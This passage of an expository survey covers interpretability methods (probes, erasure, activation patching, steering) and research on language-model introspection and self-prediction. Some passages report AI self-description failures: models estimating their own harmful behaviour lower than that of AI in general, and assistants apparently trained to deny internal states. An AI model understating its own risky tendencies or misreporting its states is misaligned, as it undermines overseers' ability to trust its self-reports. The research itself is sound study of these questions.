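Here g is the list of activations and w_k is the list of weights for answer k. The probe gives the answer with the highest score. Researchers can also use the weights to edit the activations, because adding w_k to g raises the score for k.

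A probe can extract information from a network by performing computations that the network itself doesn't perform. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, imagine a network that receives the moves of a board game and merely stores them. A powerful probe could learn the rules of the game and work out the position of the pieces from the stored moves. This is why researchers prefer simple probes. Yetman compares a probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult can too, and if a linear probe can extract a fact, the network's later layers should be able to as well. But the later layers might still be able to extract a fact when the probe fails.

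Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, check whether a probe is too powerful. The researcher gives the inputs arbitrary labels, such as a random number for each word, and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. The network's training did not involve these labels, so a probe that learns them must be memorising. If it does almost as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real ones, its success with the real ones is weak evidence that the network represents them.

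Other controls check whether the network has done anything to make the fact readable. Li and colleagues say that a network has learned a world model only if a function as simple as the probe could not read the same facts off the network's input. (They use "world model" for any world-representation, whether or not it predicts the effects of actions.) Simple counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear model of geography, so a probe that finds the locations of cities in a language model may be finding something that was already in the text. Li and colleagues also suggest replacing the network's early layers with a random function to see whether a probe does just as well.

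A probe may also detect a different fact that usually accompanies the intended one. Yetman describes an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were right 72 to 97 percent of the time, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, sometimes to below chance. The probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

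No probe, however good its controls, could tell the two robots apart, because their flags carry the same information.

### Erasing a fact or replacing it

Erasure removes information about a fact from a network's activations, to see whether the network needs it. In the simplest version, the researcher takes a direction w that a probe uses, scaled to length 1, and subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

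g′ = g − (w · g) w

Afterwards w · g′ is zero for every input, so the direction w no longer distinguishes inputs. Other directions may still encode the fact, so iterative nullspace projection trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats. In the two robots, erasure means fixing the flag at 0. The first robot would then take the long way 20 percent of the time whether or not the corridor was blocked, and the second would behave as before.

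If a network does worse after an erasure, the researcher still has to show that the missing information, rather than general damage, caused the decline. If the activations represented parts of speech, erasing that information should harm the network's grammar more than its ability to tell dogs from horses. Harding also proposes checking that probes for other properties give roughly the same results after the edit as before.

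If the network does just as well as before, the result is also ambiguous. Yetman compares this to a house struck by lightning during a grease fire. The house would have burned down without the lightning, but that does not show that the lightning did nothing. A network can likewise have two states that are each enough to produce the same output. A researcher can test for this by rerunning the network on the same input with one state removed, then the other, then both.

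Activation patching replaces information instead of removing it. The researcher runs the network on one input, such as a picture of a blocked corridor, and saves some of its activations. The researcher then runs it on a picture of a clear corridor, overwrites the corresponding activations with the saved ones, and runs the rest of the network. If the network now chooses a detour, the patched activations caused it. A related method, steering, adds a vector, such as a probe's weights w_k, to the activations. These tests are more demanding than erasure because the researcher must predict a particular new behaviour, which general damage to the network is unlikely to produce.

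### What each test can establish

The table matches these tests to Yetman's four conditions for representation, illustrated earlier with the map of Toronto, and to three criteria from Harding. Under Harding's criteria, the activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

| Yetman's condition | Harding's criterion | Test |
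|---|---|---|
| Information: the state carries information about the fact | Information | A probe reads the fact, and does better than its controls |
| Exploitability: the system can use that information | Part of use | The probe is simple enough that later layers could do the same |
| Behaviour: using it enables robust behaviour towards the fact | Use | An edit to the state changes that behaviour in the expected way, in varied situations |
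| Role: the state helps to cause that behaviour | Use | The same edit works, while random or unrelated edits do not |
| None | Misrepresentation | An edit that makes the state false leads to the matching mistake |

The second robot's flag meets the first two conditions but not the fourth.

Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. Yetman objects that a representation should help explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other. This seems right about what representations are for. But any experiment uses particular tasks, so a claim about a network's behaviour in general needs evidence from several.

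### Othello-GPT

The best-known early test used Othello-GPT, a network trained in 2022 by a team led by Kenneth Li on millions of move lists from the board game Othello. The lists contained entries such as F5 and D6 but no rules or description of the board. At its best, the network made legal moves 99.99 percent of the time. The team then retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, and 99.98 percent of its moves in ordinary games were still legal. It could not have done this by remembering games, but it might have used rules of thumb instead of representing the board.

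The team trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 percent. But only non-linear probes worked, so the probes might have been computing part of the board state themselves. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked if they classified each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent). The network therefore represented the board relative to the player about to move, much as a robot may represent obstacles relative to itself. However, the network predicted both players' moves, so "mine" did not refer to the network itself.

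Nanda's team then edited the activations to turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the player's own. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, although its input, the list of moves, was the same. This is good evidence that its representation of the board guided its predictions. That influence varied, since late in a game the network often computed its move before it had computed the state of the board. This is probably because almost every empty square is then a legal move.

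### An agent that plans

Othello-GPT only predicted legal moves, but Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that pursues a goal. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the results of its actions.

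The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues guessed that the network represented two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. For both, the possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. A linear probe for one square had 160 weights, 32 for each of the five answers. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself instead of the network's activations.

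Together, the probes' answers formed a plan made up of routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate during the wait. To test tracking, they also added a wall across a planned route during a game. In the examples they show, the agent then planned a different route.

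To test whether the representations guide action, the researchers built levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the square where the long route began. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle the long way. In 200 levels the two routes were for the agent, and in another 200 they were for a box. The table compares the probes' vectors with random vectors of similar size.

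| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five sets of vectors. Results for the random sets varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points for the agent's route in layer 3. Some random edits must therefore have diverted the agent quite often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. The clearest comparison is for the box's route in layer 3, where random vectors rarely worked and their results varied much less.

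The box results are also more relevant, because a box's route is a fact about the world outside the agent, while the agent's own route is partly a fact about its tendencies. But both kinds of state are plans, and like the robot's goal cell, a plan can become true because the agent acts on it. When the edited agent pushed the box the long way, it made the edited state accurate. The experiment shows that states about where boxes will go help determine where the agent pushes them. It does not test whether the agent would act on a false representation of where the boxes are now.

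### Steering a prediction

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) examines how editing a language model's activations changes its answers. The researchers asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Its average activations for the seven answers lay around a loop in the order of the week. Steering usually moves activations in a straight line, which cuts across the loop on the way from Tuesday to Friday. With this method, the model's answer tended to jump between non-adjacent days. When the researchers moved the activations around the loop instead, the answer passed through Wednesday and Thursday.

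The researchers repeated the test with months, letters and ages. On average, steering along the curve kept the model's outputs 2.8 times closer to its normal outputs than steering in a straight line did. They also trained a network to predict the next frame of a video of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve of the network's normal activations made the car in the predicted frames climb smoothly, while steering in a straight line made it blur and then jump to the end of its path.

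In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) set a harder test, in which a single edit had to change a whole series of predictions. Their network predicts the movements of two discs that can collide, and holds its current state in 192 activations. They edited the activations once, as if one disc had suddenly changed speed in one direction, and let the network predict the next 12 steps without further input. An edit passed if the predictions matched a simulator's results for the same change and the edit left unaffected quantities alone.

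Edits that combined four directions in the space of activations were enough. Liu and Chen then tried the same procedure, without changes, on three newly trained networks. Two passed both with and without collisions, and the third passed only with collisions. Random edits of the same size failed in all three. After one step, only a few percent of the edit's influence remained within the four directions and the rest had spread through the network's other activations, so the four directions did not represent speed separately from the rest of the network.

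Edits to a disc's position gave no such evidence. The predictions passed the basic accuracy test after the intended edit, which alone would have looked like a success, but they also passed it in the two controls, a random edit and no edit.

Neither the disc network nor the video network chooses actions, so these experiments show only that representations guide predictions. For the representations to guide action, an agent would have to use such predictions to decide what to do.

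### Edits that leave the normal range

An edit can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and what the network does next may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a network's normal activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1 around zero, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Replacing the second number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. The researchers also found that three common editing methods produced unusual activations in real networks.

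This is harmless if the later layers ignore the unusual part, but otherwise it can mislead experimenters. Grant and colleagues show this with a tiny network that adds the outputs of three units and answers "A" if the total is above zero. Two inputs of type A give totals of 0.25 and 0.5, and two of type B give 0. They edit each B input by adding the difference between the average activations for A and for B, and both then produce the answer "A". One gets this answer from a unit that is also active for a normal A input, but the other gets it entirely from the third unit, which is inactive for all four normal inputs. An experimenter who saw only the answers would wrongly conclude that both edits had worked through the network's usual mechanism.

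The risk is greater for large edits. Yetman describes an experiment in which researchers set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, to ten times its original value. The model then produced text about the bridge where it otherwise would not have, including statements that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strength.

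Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping edited activations close to normal ones. Grant and colleagues trained their editing method with a penalty for unusual activations. In a small artificial network, the penalty reduced a measure of the difference between edited and normal activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and more than 99 percent of the edits still had the intended effect. They warn that some risk remains, because even a small departure from normal activations can activate an unused pathway.

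The results of Wurgaft and colleagues are further evidence against the idea that edits work mainly by forcing a network into abnormal states. When the activations were kept close to normal, which should have weakened the edits' effect if that idea were right, the model's answers moved through the days in order. In the Sokoban experiment, the edited agent went on to solve the whole puzzle by another route, which would be unlikely if it were only reacting erratically to unusual activations.

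### Whether the tests assume what they are looking for

A researcher has to guess what a network represents before training a probe for it, so an intervention may seem to assume the model it is supposed to find. This worry is most serious when the researcher uses a very flexible function to match activations to the facts. Grant and colleagues cite an argument by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough non-linear function can match a network to any causal model. A successful patch would then reveal more about the matching function than about the network.

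When the function is simple, the guess can turn out to be wrong. Linear probes for black and white discs failed in Othello-GPT, and Liu and Chen's position edits failed their controls. Because such a test can fail, it does not assume its conclusion. It can still miss a representation that uses unexpected categories, as the first linear probes missed "mine" and "yours". Richens and colleagues' procedure needs no such guess because it does not use the network's internal states.

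### Representing the record instead of the world

Othello-GPT received only lists of moves, so its representation tracks the board only as long as the list is accurate. If someone knocked a disc off a real board during a game, the network's state would not change unless the list did. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) therefore separates the question of whether language models understand human language from the question of whether this gives them an understanding of the world. An experiment that edits a model's activations and then measures the text it writes could answer the first question without answering the second.

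A state can represent something even when an intermediate link connects the two. Yetman points out that cells in the first visual area of the brain respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain uses their signals as information about objects. Edits to activations can show which state a model uses, but they cannot settle the question of grounding, which is how text could connect the model's states to the world. To find out whether that state follows the record or the world, a researcher needs cases where the two differ. For example, the researcher could give the model a list of moves with a known mistake, together with a photograph of the actual board.

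### Models that hold together only in places

A network can also predict well with an incoherent model of the world, as Keyon Vafa and colleagues have argued. Freeborn proposes that this is typical of neural networks. He says a system understands something if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to its target and supports reliable predictions. He thinks many networks meet this standard but that their understanding is "fractured". By this he means that they rely on many fragments that each work locally, instead of a few general principles, and that their internal variables often don't match the natural ones. According to Li and colleagues, careful studies of Othello-GPT found that it used brittle rules of thumb alongside its representation of the board.

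This limits how far a result generalises, but it does not undermine the evidence from successful edits, since a partly correct map can still guide a driver. Li and colleagues allow for a "local" world model, which explains a network's behaviour only in some situations, and they doubt that general-purpose systems contain anything broader.

The Sokoban results have a similar limit. Bush and colleagues made each set of 200 levels by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, so it covered fewer kinds of situation than 200 separate designs would have. They also found that the agent formed sensible plans in levels with five or six boxes, although it had trained only on levels with four. This is some evidence that the agent could also plan in unfamiliar puzzles, but it comes from reading the agent's plans in a few examples. A stronger test would be to edit the plans in the levels with more boxes and see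 whether the agent followed the edited plans there too.

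## Testing whether a system's self-descriptions depend on its internal states

Asking a language model about its inner workings shows little by itself, because its training text is full of people describing their own thoughts, and it can imitate those descriptions whether or not they are true of it. Researchers can also edit the model's activations and check whether its statements about itself change, just as they edit a network's activations to see whether its moves change.

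### What counts as introspection

In people, introspection usually means a distinctive, direct way of knowing one's own mental states. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a less demanding definition for language models, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and a causal process connects the state to the description. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) criticise this definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*.

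Song and colleagues think this is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person says "I have a fever", which is true, and the fever caused them to say it. But they learned this from the thermometer, as anyone else in the room could have.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four stricter criteria.

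| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims to know something it doesn't know |
| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | A model calls itself a transformer only because its developer trained it to |
| Internality | The state's influence does not pass through text the model has already written | A model rereads its own odd answers and concludes that someone has tampered with it |
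| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact that it is in the state before reporting it | A model with an impulse to write "love" completes "I am thinking about" with that word |

Grounding requires a self-report to track the state it describes, and internality rules out cases like the thermometer. The last criterion, that a model register that it is in a state before reporting it, is the hardest to test. A model that blurts out "love" has put a state into words without meeting this criterion. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet it, from questions that a model cannot answer just by blurting something out.

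### Concept injection

Lindsey's main method is concept injection, a form of steering in which the researcher chooses the internal state and then asks the model about it. For the concept "bread", it works as follows.

1. The researcher asks the model to talk about bread and records one layer's activations just before the answer begins.
2. Subtracting the average activations for many other words leaves a vector, v, that stands for bread.
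3. In a new conversation, the researcher explains that it is possible to inject thoughts into the model, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
4. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, the researcher adds the vector to the layer's activations, h, at a chosen strength, α:

h′ = h + αv

The model succeeds if its answer is coherent, reports an injected thought and names the right concept. It must also report the thought before it writes the concept's name, since otherwise the report might be based on an odd word in its own answer. In one failed trial, the model wrote that it detected nothing, used "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then reported that something was strange.

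In these 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, they never reported an injected thought. They usually didn't report weak injections, and very strong ones made them write about the injected concept. For example, after a strong injection of "dust", the model described a tiny speck of dust as if it could see it.

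Success in one trial out of five still counts as tracking, though weak. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and a model reports 20 percent of the injections and never raises a false alarm. A "yes" then means an injection certainly occurred, but after a "no" the chance of an injection is still 44 percent. The answer carries about 0.11 bits of information, compared with 0.53 bits for the warehouse robot's corridor flag.

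An injection might also make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the model did not answer yes more often.

### Two causal paths to a correct report

Even when an injection causes a correct report, the report may not depend on the state it describes. This is causal bypassing, the problem that also affected the robot whose camera controlled its motors without going through the flag. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, credit Morris and Plunkett with formulating it for experiments on introspection. There are two possible paths:

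- **Through the state:** the injection puts the model in an unusual state, the model registers this, and it therefore writes "yes".
- **Around the state:** the injection makes the model write "yes" directly, and the unusual state is a side effect that the report does not depend on.

The same difficulty arises in training experiments. If researchers train a model to make risky choices and it then describes itself as a risk-taker, the training may have produced the choices and the description separately.

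Detecting an injected concept is better evidence that a model's self-descriptions depend on its internal states than naming the concept is. The vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model has registered anything about its internal state. It is harder to see how that vector could directly produce "yes, I detect an injected thought", because bread has nothing to do with injections.

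One reply is that language models can prepare for words they will write later, so a model inclined to write about bread might say that it detects a thought because this lets it mention bread. Lindsey tested this by telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could also mention bread after answering "no". Claude Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18 percent of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues gave two open models a prompt that rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. The models still detected some injections and raised no false alarms.

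Macar and colleagues also tested whether some vectors simply push the model towards "yes". If so, injecting a vector in the opposite direction should make "yes" less likely. For each of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, they injected the difference between the two vectors, first in one direction and then in the other. In 23.3 percent of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times, which a simple push towards "yes" cannot explain.

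These results make the simplest bypasses unlikely, but they do not rule out every way a self-description could bypass the internal state, because nobody knows everything that a concept vector does inside a model.

### Detecting an injection without knowing what it is

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both detected the injection and named the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) scored detection and naming separately, using 821 concepts and two large open models. When they injected concepts into the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9 percent of the injections, counting only its coherent answers. It named the right concept at most 13.9 percent of the time in any layer. Llama 3.1 405B reached 31.7 percent for detection and 12.9 percent for naming.

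When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. A model with partial access to the injected concept might instead make related errors, such as mistaking "bread" for "cake". Qwen's wrong guesses also came earlier than its correct ones, about 12 words into the answer.

In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began its answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but when they were made in the later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it is, and that continued injection eventually pushes it towards the right word. Their account resembles an influential view of human introspection, that we notice something going on in our minds and then make up the details.

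Their controls also show that some of the "yes" answers have nothing to do with introspection. With one of the settings that worked well for detection, Qwen output "yes" 29 percent of the time when asked whether it could feel itself having hands, and 16.3 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The rate was higher for the real question, but a researcher who used only everyday questions as controls would have missed this effect.

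*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found more sign of the injected concept itself, even after the injection had ended. The researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation, stopped, and then asked the model about it. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has processed and uses them to process later text, so any effect of the injection on the answer had to come through those stored results.

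At first, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability rose to 39.9 percent after an injection and 0.8 percent without one.

The researchers gave the model a list of nine concepts to test whether it could tell which one they had injected. Perfect identification would provide log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information. They recovered 0.61 bits without the document, 1.05 bits with it, and 1.66 bits with the best of 24 prompts. With that prompt, they could identify "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

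These figures do not refute Lederman and Mahowald. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read the concept from the model's late layers, where the signal was stronger than in its final output. Lederman and Mahowald point out that an injection can leave lasting effects that the model does not recognise as effects of an injection. If the stored results merely made "programming" a more likely word, the model would favour it on any list.

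The results also depend heavily on the prompt. The explanatory document that helped the Qwen model reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. A prompt that wrongly described the intervention as retraining worked about as well for Qwen as the correct description, so Qwen may have detected a change without identifying the kind of change.

### How a disturbance becomes a report

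Macar and colleagues traced the path from injection to report inside another open model, Gemma 3 27B. They found "gate" features, patterns of activity that make the model answer "no" by default. An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, called "evidence carriers", which suppress the gates. When the gates are suppressed enough, the model can answer "yes".

The researchers tested the gates by intervening on them. Resetting the most important gates to their normal values during an injection cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Giving the gates their injection values when there was no injection made the model report an injection up to 25.1 percent of the time. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming the concept. When the researchers started the model's answer with "yes", it still named the right concept 46.2 percent of the time with the gates reset, down from 57.7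 percent. Detecting an injection and naming the concept therefore seem to depend on largely separate mechanisms.

The mechanism mostly develops during the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma reported an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, whose developers released versions from several stages of training, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

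Training can also hide a model's ability to report its internal states. Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests. Detection of the disturbance rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. They suspect that assistants learn to deny having thoughts, and that this suppresses accurate reports as well as false ones. If so, a model's denial is weak evidence that it has no internal representation of the disturbance.

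In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a task that makes causal bypassing less likely. They showed a model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to reply at once with the label of the affected word, or with "none". If the injected concept was bread, an impulse to write about bread would not help the model choose between label 6 and label 7.

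| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

The figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time. Some labels led to serious failures that the averages obscure. With digits in shuffled order, for example, Llama reported an injection in 87 percent of the trials that had none. Zou and colleagues tested only concepts that had done well in an earlier round, so accuracy would be lower for ordinary concepts.

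The researchers traced the answers to attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. A group of 32 "gate heads" influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it chose. The researchers then used activation patching to combine gate-head outputs from an injection at one word with router-head outputs from an injection at another. The model named the word used for the router-head outputs in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the word used for the gate-head outputs in 3 to 5 percent.

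Some critics think that such models detect anomalies rather than introspect. Zou and colleagues answer that noticing an anomaly in one's own processing can be a form of introspection. They also injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors, and the models located these less than 7 percent of the time. This shows that the models do not respond to every large disturbance. It is weaker evidence that they respond to meaning, because the researchers had chosen concepts that were easy to locate but had not selected the random vectors in this way.

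### Knowing oneself better than an outsider could

Grounding requires a causal link between a state and a report, which even a thermometer can have. A separate test is whether a system has privileged access, meaning a way of learning about itself that others lack. Song and colleagues include this in their definition of introspection, counting a process only if it gives a system more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less.

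They applied it to an example from Comsa and Shanahan, in which a model writes a sentence and then judges whether its temperature is high or low. Temperature, T, controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The model gives each possible next word a score, then chooses a word with probability proportional to exp(score / T). If there are only two possible words, with scores of 2 and 0, the model chooses the first 98 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but only 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 2.

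Song and colleagues asked four models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at many temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. They were also no better at estimating their own temperature than at estimating another model's from the same prompt and sentence.

This is a good objection to the original example, but it has little bearing on introspection in general. The temperature takes effect after the network has computed its scores, so the network may have no internal state that carries information about the temperature. Even a model that could introspect on its activations would still have to infer the temperature from its text.

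Felix Binder and colleagues had found a positive result with a different design. According to Lederman and Mahowald, Binder's team showed that a model could predict its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations of its answers help others predict what it will do. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

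gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 percent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

Any sensible explanation might help, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by a small but consistent margin of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. This advantage may reflect similarity between how a model answers and how it explains, rather than self-observation. For example, a model that gives great weight to age when diagnosing patients may also do so when explaining a diagnosis, without observing how it reached that diagnosis.

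Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, gave the outside predictor more information. They collected unexpected behaviours and tested which changes to the prompt removed them. In one case, a model misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters. They then trained two models of about eight billion parameters to predict the effects of such changes, each on data about itself and, separately, on the same kind of data about the other model. Training improved the predictions, but the models predicted their own behaviour no better than the outside predictor did.

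In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models predict their own general tendencies, such as how often they abandon a correct answer about chemistry when a user objects, compared with one about history. They measured such rates for twelve models across nine evaluations and correlated them with the models' own predictions. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

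The models' predictions of their own behaviour correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.04 when they saw only a general description of the situation, and at 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. But when the researchers asked how "capable AI agents in general" would behave on the same questions, the answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35, though this comparison is somewhat unfair because averaging many answers removes noise. In a fairer comparison, a model's predictions correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25.

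The one reliable effect of asking models about themselves was on evaluations of harmful behaviour, where their estimates based on a general description were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

| Study | What the model predicts or explains | Whom the model has to beat | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Its own behaviour, after training | A model trained on records of that behaviour | Yes |
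| Mayne and colleagues | Why it gave one answer | A model that gave the same answer | 1.7 to 4.3 points |
| Song and colleagues | Its temperature setting | A model shown the same prompt and sentence | None |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether changing a prompt would change its behaviour | A model trained on the same data | None |
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often it behaves in a certain way | Answers about AI in general, and other models' answers | Almost none |

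Differences in design explain part of the disagreement. Mayne and colleagues gave their outsider a single answer, while Karvonen and colleagues gave theirs many examples of the target's behaviour. An advantage over an outsider with little evidence might disappear once the outsider has more. But a lack of evidence cannot explain Binder and colleagues' positive result, since their outsider also had training.

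Self-prediction also depends on what the model has to predict. While a model is producing an answer, its activations may contain information about that answer, but they may not represent the rate of a behavior across hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this as a reason for their result. It would also explain how a model could detect an injected thought but be unable to predict how often it gives in to pressure.

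### Whether self-representations guide action

A robot's battery register is useful because it makes the robot return to its charger, whether or not the robot can report the reading. Similarly, a language model might use a representation of its own confidence without describing it. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested whether models do this, using two games inspired by research on animals, which cannot report their confidence in words.

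In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The team's aim is to get as many answers right as possible, so the model should hand over the questions it would probably get wrong. Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions. Because a model could also judge difficulty from a question's length or topic, he used partial correlations to measure how strongly the model's choices were related to its earlier results after removing the effect of such clues.

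Many models were more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong, but the partial correlation was never above 0.3. Correctness is a crude measure of confidence, since a model can be confident and wrong. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the probabilities a model had given to the possible answers, which is high when the model is undecided. Entropy predicted delegation better, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model, but it still accounted for only about a quarter of the remaining variation in that model's choices.

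In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it the answer, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have said and avoid it. For comparison, he also ran a version in which he told the model only that its answer had been lost. Some recent models changed their answers more often when told the answer was wrong than when told it was lost, though the effect was modest. He tested other explanations for this and could rule them out only for OpenAI's GPT models.

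These games show that a model's choices are related to its uncertainty, but not that a representation of uncertainty causes the choices. An unfamiliar word in a question could make a model uncertain and, through a separate path, make it delegate. A stronger test would lower only the internal confidence signal and measure whether the model delegates more often.

A model might also use information about its internal states to control them. Lindsey found that telling a model to think about aquariums while it copied an unrelated sentence strengthened its internal representation of aquariums. But the instruction included the word "aquariums", so the model could have responded to the word without monitoring its internal states.

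In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) had models repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and try to maximise a score they received after each repetition. They did not tell the models what the score measured. It came from a probe that measured, for example, how positive the sentence seemed in the model's activations. The models could raise the score only by changing their internal states, because the text had to stay the same.

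In the main example, the activations became more positive over time even when the researchers rewarded negative ones or gave random scores. The feedback had a real effect in some settings, but it was small and inconsistent across four models and three datasets. The models may have been unable to control their activations or may not have inferred what the score measured. Either way, the experiment gives no good evidence that they can use private information about their activations to regulate those activations.

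### Whether there is a lasting self to describe

One philosophical objection to calling any of this introspection is that a language model has no persisting subject. When someone says "I was nervous this morning", the person speaking is the one who was nervous. The same language model can run thousands of conversations at once, with no shared memory unless a developer adds one, and it can write in the voices of many different characters. If no single subject both has the state and reports it, the objection goes, then "I" refers to nothing and the report is not about a self.

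Within one conversation, however, the stored results that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used do last, and they connect a model's earlier state to its later answer. Lindsey found a similar connection by inserting the word "bread" into a model's answer where it did not belong. When asked about the word afterwards, the model called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. Its later statement depended on its earlier state, as a robot's battery report depends on its battery, and neither connection requires a subject beyond the system itself.

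The character a model is playing can also affect whether its self-reports are accurate. In Macar and colleagues' experiments, Gemma reported injections that had not happened when it wrote as a named character in a story, but not when it answered as an assistant, or even when the researchers swapped the roles of user and assistant. In such a story, "I" may refer to the character, and a sentence about what the character notices need not describe the network.

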